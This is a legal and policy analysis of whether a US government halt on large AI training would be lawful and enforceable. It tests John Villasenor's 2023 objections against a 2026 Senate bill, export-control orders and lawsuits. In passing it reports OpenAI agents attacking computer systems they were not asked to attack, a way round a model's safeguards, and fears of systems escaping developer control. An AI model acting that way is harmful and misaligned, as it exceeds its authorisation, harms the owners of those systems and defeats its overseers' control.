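# John Villasenor's legal objections to a government-mandated pause on AI training

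## What Villasenor argued in 2023, and a bill to test it on

In April 2023 John Villasenor argued that a US government order to stop training large AI systems would be "legally dubious, unenforceable, and easily circumvented". Villasenor is a professor of electrical engineering, law, public policy and management at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation that published his argument as *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*. He was responding to an open letter that asked for such a halt. No one had drafted an order at the time, but a bill that would impose a halt has been before Congress since September 2026.

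A large AI model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, consists mostly of many billions of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers by running the model over large amounts of data, measuring how far its output falls from what the data contain, and repeatedly adjusting the weights a little. Engineers measure the size of this process by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, and lawmakers usually do the same. Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. A halt on training therefore leaves existing models in use. Villasenor distinguished a moratorium, which a government orders, from a pause, which companies choose.

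### The letter and the reply

The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology. Dated 22 March and eventually signed by more than 31,000 people, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". The letter gives no further detail on how they might do so. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, while policymakers built new regulators, audits and liability rules.

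Villasenor replied on 11 April with six objections. The first was that a national halt would delay the benefits AI will bring to drug development, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and education, as well as others that nobody can foresee.

Villasenor then wrote that no federal or state body has "clear legal authority" to halt training. His example was the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. An advocacy group had asked the agency to stop new GPT releases in the same week as the letter, as the institute noted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Congress has broad power over trade among the states under the Commerce Clause of the Constitution. Villasenor added that this power has limits, but he did not name one that a training moratorium would cross. He also raised the First Amendment, which protects speech and, as courts read it,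 the receipt of information. He saw a "good (though untested)" argument that a company has a right to train a model on a dataset it built without breaching copyright or contract.

Villasenor next argued that a moratorium would be hard to enforce. The government would not raid companies and could not check them all, so it would have to rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance. Unless a whistleblower came forward, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect", because data and computing power, unlike uranium and centrifuges, are easy to get and have many lawful uses. He addressed the scope of the ban mostly through questions: what size of system would it cover, who would measure it, and could anyone write the threshold without leaving loopholes? He ended by predicting that a quarrel would break out as the six months ran down and that other countries would carry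 on training.

These claims vary a good deal in strength, and Villasenor's closing summary is bolder than the argument before it. He calls a moratorium "difficult to effectively enforce" in the body of the Brookings article, but "unenforceable" in the last paragraph. He also treats the loopholes as an open question in the middle and as a settled fact at the end, without further argument. He was more careful about the law. He predicted that a moratorium from an agency or from Congress "would immediately be challenged in court", but he did not predict that the challengers would win or write that a moratorium would be unconstitutional. He also did not object to pausing as such, since he thought companies and universities have every right to decide whether and how fast they work on AI.

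Hardly anyone else took up the legal question. A year after the letter, Will Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, called Villasenor's article "one of the few analyses of this topic" in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (2024). He also looked through a symposium on pausing AI hosted the previous September by the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people worried about AI risk write, and found no discussion of the law that would have to support a ban. Two months after Rinehart's article, the magazine Congressional Digest reprinted an excerpt from Villasenor's article as his contribution to *Pros and Cons of Regulating AI* (2024).

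### The 2026 bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, moved toward a training moratorium in stages. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. In August he wrote to ask the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop building machines that humans cannot control. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) quoted his warning that if they did not act, "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate will". On 3 September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

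Sanders and Casar begin their case for compulsion with the voluntary pauses that Villasenor's argument allowed. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, listed promises the companies had made. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if they could no longer operate their systems safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office said none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honour these commitments. Letting companies pause voluntarily does little for the public if none of them does so, and competition gives each a reason not to go first.

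The bill has two main prohibitions. The first would permanently ban the development and deployment of "artificial superintelligence". Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second is a temporary moratorium on work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define by training compute. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public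 release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Individuals who violate or try to circumvent either prohibition would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which they don't define in their summary.

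Some employees of the leading laboratories have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but its prospects are poor. The Associated Press, in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), carried by ABC News, gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for heavy regulation among the members elected in November, but any bill must still survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again.

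The bill is a useful test of Villasenor's argument whether or not it passes. He had to object to a moratorium in general, whereas this one would come from Congress rather than an agency and has a numerical threshold, prison terms and no fixed end.

### Delayed benefits

Supporters of a pause don't deny that it would delay whatever new models would have done. They disagree with Villasenor about how much that is and what the public would get in exchange.

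On the amount, the Future of Life Institute answered in 2023 that its proposal was narrow. It would affect only the largest training runs, by a very small number of developers, and would leave existing systems on the market. Casar makes the same defence of the 2026 bill, which he says would not pause all AI, and he welcomes the "medical breakthroughs" he expects from the technology. This answers only part of the objection. It protects the benefits of existing models and of smaller new ones, but Villasenor was also thinking of benefits that nobody can list in advance. If some of those need larger models, no exemption written today will protect them.

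The public would get time in exchange, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has asked most directly what that time would be for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. Studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks this has changed, and that the matter is now urgent for two reasons. AI does a growing part of the work of building the next AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on making models reliably do what people intend.

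Amodei's view is significant because he expects such large benefits from AI. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. On his account, Villasenor's objection was sound in 2023 but has since lost force. However, his "year or two" is a judgement unsupported by measurement, and he has interests of his own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief proposed to slow it, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

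Karpf also reported favourable responses to the essay from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX. None of this amounts to support for a moratorium. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He wants outside evaluators working inside each company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He concedes that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Sanders takes the opposite view. When he introduced the bill, he said that a driver racing towards a cliff brakes rather than easing off the gas.

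They differ over whether a full stop gains more safety for each month of lost benefits than a slowdown does. One argument for a stop is that researchers could keep studying current models, which Amodei himself describes as an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well, while no one trained larger ones. But a stop would also give up all the benefits that carefully built larger models would have delivered in the meantime, and Amodei thinks it is possible to build them safely. If he is right, Villasenor's objection still counts heavily against a moratorium, though no longer against a slowdown.

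### The missing end date

Villasenor expected a six-month moratorium to end in a dispute over whether to extend it, lift it or rewrite the list of forbidden activities. Meanwhile, he argued, companies could not sensibly plan their hiring, research spending or products. The Future of Life Institute's staff partly conceded the point, admitting that the reforms they had in mind would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but they hoped that a pause would help gather the political will. By September 2025 the institute had dropped the fixed time limit. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it.

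Sanders and Casar have likewise tied the end of their pause to an event. This avoids the quarrel as Villasenor described it, because the factions have no approaching expiry date to fight over and the bill already sets out what follows the pause: charters, advance plans and federal approval.

Companies would still face uncertainty under the bill, and it may well be worse. Under a six-month moratorium, a firm knows the earliest day it could restart training. Under the bill, that day depends on how soon Congress funds the department, how soon the Senate confirms someone to run it, and how long its officials take to write the rules. An opponent of AI could prolong the pause at any of these stages by not acting. An administration keen on AI could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and issuing minimal rules. A drafter could set a deadline for the rules, or let the pause lapse on a fixed date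 unless Congress renewed it. Either change would help companies plan, but Villasenor's objection would apply again to a fixed date.

### Foreign competition

Villasenor noted that an American moratorium would not bind anyone abroad. Other countries would continue building large systems and would accumulate the know-how and jobs.

One of the Future of Life Institute's two answers in 2023 was that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That depends on the size of the American lead, since a country can stop for as long as it is ahead and still be level when it resumes. President Trump said in a September 2026 speech, quoted by Roll Call, that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If so, there is room for a short halt even in the race he describes. There is much less room for a halt with no end date, which could outlast any lead, so Sanders and Casar cannot use this answer.

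The institute's other answer was that nobody "wins" by launching a system that may be uncontrollable. This answer does apply to the 2026 bill, but its strength depends on what one fears most. If superintelligence would escape whoever built it, there is little to lose by coming second or by being the first to stop. But if careful developers can keep control, coming second to an authoritarian government could be a serious loss. Amodei takes the latter view, and one of his reasons for rejecting a pause is the need to keep such states from building AI first.

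The sponsors' remedy is diplomacy. Their bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies, and use tools such as export controls, which require a government licence before a technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals. The new department would work on this with the State Department. But the bill only requires the government to pursue agreements, and the domestic pause would start without waiting for one. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to pausing without an agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban. He had earlier urged Trump and President Xi Jinping of China to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal. So far the two governments have a hotline for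 reporting AI incidents, but no agreement on a mutual halt.

Villasenor's point about foreign competition was weak against the six-month pause the letter asked for, but it is much stronger against the bill. A drafter could address it by making the American pause conditional on a matching one in China, but then neither might ever begin. American officials would also have to check that Chinese laboratories had stopped, and Villasenor doubted that they could check even American ones.

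## Finding legal authority for a halt on training

A government needs a law authorising it to order a halt to AI training. A federal agency has only the powers Congress has granted it, and a president's power to stop private business at home is limited in much the same way. In 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War because no statute authorised it. Testing Villasenor's claim that no existing body has "clear legal authority" therefore means checking what powers the statutes grant.

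### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission Act lets the commission act against deceptive practices, unfair practices and unfair methods of competition. Deception means misleading consumers, and a company that trains a model in private has not told consumers anything. A company that promised to stop unsafe work and then continued it might be more vulnerable to a deception claim, but the usual remedy is an order to stop making the false promise, not to stop training.

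Unfairness looks more promising. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits "to consumers or to competition". In 2023 a challenger could have answered that training injures nobody and that any harm comes later, when people use the model. That answer is weaker after the attack by OpenAI's agents, which began in July 2026 inside the company's supposedly protected environment, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Still, the owner of a hacked server is not obviously a consumer, and the next training run may hurt no one.

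The commission has made companies destroy models before. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage firm, to delete face-recognition algorithms it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. But that order rested on what one company did with its customers' data, and the commission would need a general rule to stop a whole industry. To make a rule against unfair practices, it must first show that the conduct is prevalent and then go through a procedure that usually takes years, so a six-month halt would come far too late. A federal court in Texas held in 2024 that the commission cannot make substantive rules on unfair methods of competition, and threw out its ban on agreements that stop workers from joining competitors.

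In the Brookings article, Villasenor added that it would be ironic for the commission, whose job is to protect competition, to make rivals act "in lockstep" to stop and later restart their work. The irony alone would not make an order unlawful, but the statute's test includes weighing benefits to competition. A company could therefore use his remark to argue that the race to build better models is a benefit the commission must count.

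A coordinated slowdown is a bigger legal problem when companies arrange it themselves. In September 2026 a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the antitrust laws for allegedly agreeing to slow down, which would make paid AI subscriptions worth less. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reported that the plaintiff dates much of the alleged coordination to the day Amodei published his essay on pacing. Companies obeying a binding federal order would have a much better defence, so those that want a slowdown have a reason to prefer an order to a private understanding.

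### Defence production and emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and make firms put defence contracts ahead of other work. In 2023 President Biden used the Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests, in an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Rinehart found no clear provision in the Act for stopping AI work.

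A government lawyer could argue that the allocation power in the Defense Production Act lets a president direct computing power away from large training runs. But the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Those findings don't match the concerns of people who support a halt, who are not worried about a shortage of chips for the armed forces. A challenger would also argue that Congress passed the Act to promote production.

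Rinehart found no clear power in the president's emergency authorities either. The main one is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions. Once a president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad, the Act allows him to block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. That power is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model on its own servers. The government might point to foreign shareholders, or to foreign spies trying to steal the weights, but the danger that supporters of a halt describe comes from the American laboratory.

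Congress also limited this Act through the Berman Amendments of 1988 and 1994, which bar the president from using it to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" such as books, films and news, in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Datasets from abroad, and answers that a model sends abroad, are arguably informational materials too. But the exemption protects the movement of information across borders, not training itself. For a domestic halt, the bigger obstacle is therefore the lack of a foreign connection.

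Any attempt to apply one of these statutes to AI training would also have to satisfy the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had read a provision of the Clean Air Act as allowing it to set limits that would push electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a power of such economic and political significance needs "clear congressional authorization", and that a merely plausible reading is not enough. The Court counted it against the agency that the provision was old and seldom used, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme. A training halt under any of the statutes above would be in much the same position, because none of them mentions AI training, the industry is enormous, and Congress has debated AI for years without passing a general law to regulate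 it. Villasenor did not cite the case, but his demand for "clear" authority is close to the legal test.

In February 2026, the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, again 6–3, that the president's emergency power under the 1977 Act to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three reached the same result by ordinary reading of the text, and the dissenters thought the doctrine had no place in foreign affairs. The Court has therefore not settled how the doctrine applies to emergency economic powers. A president ordering a halt would have one advantage over a president imposing tariffs, because the Act expressly lets him prohibit transactions, but the order would still have to involve foreign property.

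### The export-control order of June 2026

The closest thing to a real test came from export law. The Commerce Department runs most American export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations also cover "deemed exports", which are releases of technology or source code to foreign nationals inside the United States. The department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never as broadly as it did with an AI model.

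On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received such a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. The company needed a licence before any foreign national could use them, inside or outside the United States, including its own staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone within hours. Officials had acted on a report, reportedly from Amazon, of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic called the flaws minor and pointed out that other public models had them too.

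The department cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this an odd basis for an order covering every foreign national in the world, especially since officials identified no military-intelligence use. The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

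It is doubtful that using the models was an export at all. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never receives the weights or the code. The department had explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

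The government's best reply relied on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreigners can copy Fable 5's abilities this way, giving them access may amount to a release. The law review's essay compares this to reconstructing source code from the version of a program that a computer runs. Programmers can do this with effort, yet the regulations exclude that version from deemed exports. Rozenshtein suggested that particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could instead count as controlled technology. That might justify filtering those answers, but it is less clear how it would justify withdrawing the whole model.

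Two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the Act requires before it controls an emerging technology, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

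Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that listed organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again, while the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributed the decision to security commitments by Anthropic, and customers began to regain access the next day. No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had sued on 23 June, dropped its case after Lutnick ended the requirement, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane.

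The order restricted access to finished models, so Anthropic remained free to train a successor throughout. A training run on American servers by American staff exports nothing. The department could come closer to a halt by requiring a licence for the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the cleanest fit for export law. That would keep many foreign researchers away from the models they help to build and might slow a laboratory badly, but the rest of its staff could continue training.

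The episode supports Villasenor on the law but complicates his prediction of an immediate court challenge. The government's authority was as uncertain as he would have guessed, yet the company obeyed within hours and negotiated, and a customer sued eleven days later. An order with doubtful legal authority can therefore work for weeks if the company it targets would rather settle than sue. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

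### Congress

Congress can write a new statute instead of relying on a broad reading of an old one. The 2026 bill would ban the work explicitly, which resolves the major questions objection to the ban itself. The remaining question is whether the Constitution lets Congress legislate on the subject at all.

In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court said the Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate three things: the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things that move in it, and activities that substantially affect it. The Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity, and because the government's argument that school violence eventually harms the national economy would have let Congress regulate almost anything. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Court struck down a law that let victims of gender-motivated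 violence sue their attackers in federal court, even though Congress had gathered extensive evidence of the economic costs of such violence.

A large training run is unlike either case because a court would not need a long chain of inference to connect it to interstate commerce. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips in a Texas data centre. It has bought the chips from a Californian designer that has them made in Taiwan, collected data from all over the internet, raised billions from investors, and plans to sell access in every state.

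A challenger would have a stronger case if it involved a university team that trains a large model on its own machines and never sells or shares it, but would still have to overcome *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). In that case, two Californian women used marijuana for medical reasons, as state law allowed, and one grew her own. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress could still ban this, because Congress had a rational basis for thinking that an exemption for home-grown marijuana would undermine its control of the national market. The same reasoning applies at least as well to model weights, which anyone with the file can copy and send across the country.

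*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) adds little to the challenger's case. Five justices agreed that the Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate existing commercial activity but not compel people to engage in it, so Congress could not use it to make people buy health insurance. (The Court upheld the requirement as a tax.) A company can comply with a training ban by doing nothing. Under the 2026 bill, the duties to obtain a charter and submit plans would fall only on companies that choose to build advanced AI. The case would matter if Congress ordered laboratories to spend the pause on safety research.

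The ban on developing superintelligence could cover activity further removed from commerce, such as a lone researcher working out a new method on paper. A drafter can address this problem by limiting the offence to training on equipment that has moved in interstate commerce. Congress added a similar limit to the school-gun law after *Lopez*, and federal appeals courts have upheld the revised version.

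The limits Villasenor mentions are real, but they would barely constrain a ban like the one in the 2026 bill. Owners of data centres left idle by a ban might instead demand compensation for a taking of their property. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, though it left room for claims based on the facts of a case. A pause with no end date would give owners a better claim than a six-month pause would. The more serious constitutional challenge to a halt by Congress would rest on free speech.

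### States and courts

State legislatures have a general power to protect health and safety, so they do not need a specific grant of power like the Commerce Clause. They could ban large training runs within their borders unless a federal law overrode them. Companies would argue that a state ban burdens interstate commerce too heavily, but that argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of them were raised in other states. A bigger problem than the legal challenge is that a company can move its training to another state.

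State attorneys general have tried existing law instead. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and also alleged a public nuisance (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). On 28 September, it asked the court to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. It argued that the defendants had publicly endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). OpenAI had already voluntarily paused training of its most capable models when Florida filed the motion, which was still pending in mid-November (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Eight other states are asking courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure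 they are aligned with human values.

Villasenor did not discuss a halt by court order, which private groups are now seeking. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. Nagle (2026), in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, described their aim as a freeze on frontier AI, the most advanced systems. The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, so plaintiffs can base their claims on violations of other laws.

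The groups argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. The blog Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful. Two concern development: making AI systems that improve themselves, and building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. Much of the groups' evidence comes from the defendants, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

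Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association. The companies have better arguments on the nuisance claim. Past break-ins may justify an order against releasing agents that hack, but a freeze on all frontier development depends mostly on harms that have not happened yet. Judges are also often reluctant to set policy for a whole industry. The major questions doctrine would not help the companies directly, since it limits federal agencies rather than state courts applying state law.

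Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of 13 November, and no defendant had filed a response. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies in the case, so any other developer could continue.

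## Defending a halt against a First Amendment challenge

Villasenor argues that the First Amendment protects the receipt of information, including information from the internet, so a company that has built a dataset without breaching copyright or contract has a right to train a large model on it. He gave the argument one short paragraph in the Brookings article and did not explain how a right to receive information implies a right to train on it. The argument needs that explanation because receiving information and running computations on it are different acts.

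### From receiving data to training on it

The right to receive information and ideas is well established. It was part of the reason the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, where many people read and argue about the news. But a training halt would not take information away from anyone. The company could keep its dataset, and its staff could read it, search it and train smaller models on it. The halt would only stop them from running training computations above a certain size.

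The government may restrict many activities even though people learn from them. In 1962 Louis Zemel wanted to visit Cuba to become a better-informed citizen, and he sued when the State Department refused to validate his passport for the trip. The Supreme Court accepted that the refusal would leave him knowing less, but ruled against him in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965). It observed that an ingenious lawyer could describe almost any restriction on action as a loss of information.

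Villasenor's best precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had barred pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records for marketing, and barred drug companies from using the records to market drugs. The Supreme Court struck the law down and wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Training turns a dataset into something new, so a company could argue that it creates information too. In February 2026, however, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, rejected such a broad reading. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), it called the sentence dictum, a remark that was not needed for the decision and does not bind later courts. On the Third Circuit's reading, Vermont lost because it had set out to suppress marketing messages it disliked.

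The law professor Jane Bambauer offered a fuller theory in *Is Data Speech?* (2014). She argued that the First Amendment protects a right to create knowledge, and that courts should ask why the government is regulating. A city that banned statistical analysis of its police records, for example, could not easily defend the ban by saying that residents could still read the records one at a time. Under Bambauer's approach, computation can deserve protection, but her test may favour the defenders of a halt. Congress would be stopping large training runs because of what the resulting systems might do, such as breaking into computers or escaping control, rather than to keep developers from learning things.

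That is also the government's best reply under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government needed the cards to run the draft, whatever message he meant to send. Under *O'Brien*, a law that regulates conduct may also restrict expression if it furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts expression no more than that interest requires. The government would argue that training is conduct and that the danger has nothing to do with anyone's ideas.

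A challenger could still object that a halt singles out an industry that makes tools for expression. Buying ink is also conduct, yet in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink. The tax exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink each publisher used in a year, so it fell on a few large newspapers. A training halt would likewise fall on a few large companies, and much of what their products make is text. The government would have to show that larger training runs are more dangerous, whereas Minnesota had no reason of that kind for taxing larger newspapers. This objection is better than Villasenor's argument because it does not require a court to treat computation as a form of reading.

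Users might sue as well. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, points out that restrictions on AI can raise serious free-speech issues when they affect human speakers or listeners, even though the AI is not human. A law that withdrew an existing chatbot would affect its users. Users would have a weaker claim against a training halt, because they would be seeking answers from a model that does not exist.

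### The copyright condition

Villasenor assumed that the company had obtained its data lawfully. In April 2023 it was unclear how easily a developer could do that, and the courts have since partly settled the question.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held that training a language model on copyrighted books was fair use, which the Copyright Act allows without the owner's permission. He also approved of Anthropic buying and scanning printed books, but he did not excuse the company for keeping a library of more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, before an appeals court could review his reasoning on training. Two days after Alsup's ruling, his colleague Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but on a narrower ground. The plaintiffs had not produced evidence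 that Meta's models harmed the market for their books, and Chhabria thought that authors with better evidence would often win. In February 2025, a judge in Delaware had rejected a fair-use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a case about a legal search tool that competed with the copyright owner. The Third Circuit agreed to hear an appeal.

A developer that buys or licenses its books can therefore be more confident than in 2023 that it meets Villasenor's condition on copyright, at least before judges who agree with Alsup. It may still have breached the terms of websites that forbid automated copying.

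Even if training is fair use, it does not follow that the First Amendment bars the government from halting it. Fair use is a defence against copyright owners and does not limit what Congress can forbid for other reasons. Someone who lawfully buys a chemistry textbook has no copyright problem, but may not use it to make explosives. The Supreme Court has described fair use as one of the ways copyright law accommodates free speech, and a challenger would quote Alsup's comparison of training to a reader learning to write. But Alsup was deciding whether Anthropic had infringed authors' copyrights, and no one had asked him whether the government could stop the training.

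### Code as speech

Rinehart added that lower courts have held software to be a kind of speech. This argument concerns what programmers write, whereas Villasenor's concerns what a company does with data it has received.

Rinehart's benchmark is *Bernstein v. United States*, in which a mathematician challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing his encryption code. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in May 1999, but that September the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The case became moot before the rehearing, so the opinion binds no court.

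*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the Sixth Circuit. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the text that programmers write and read, because they use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it left a lower court to decide whether the export rules at issue were still valid. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a publisher had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit treated the code as speech but upheld the restriction because Congress had targeted what the program did. It also held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected as speech, and a training run consists of such instructions.

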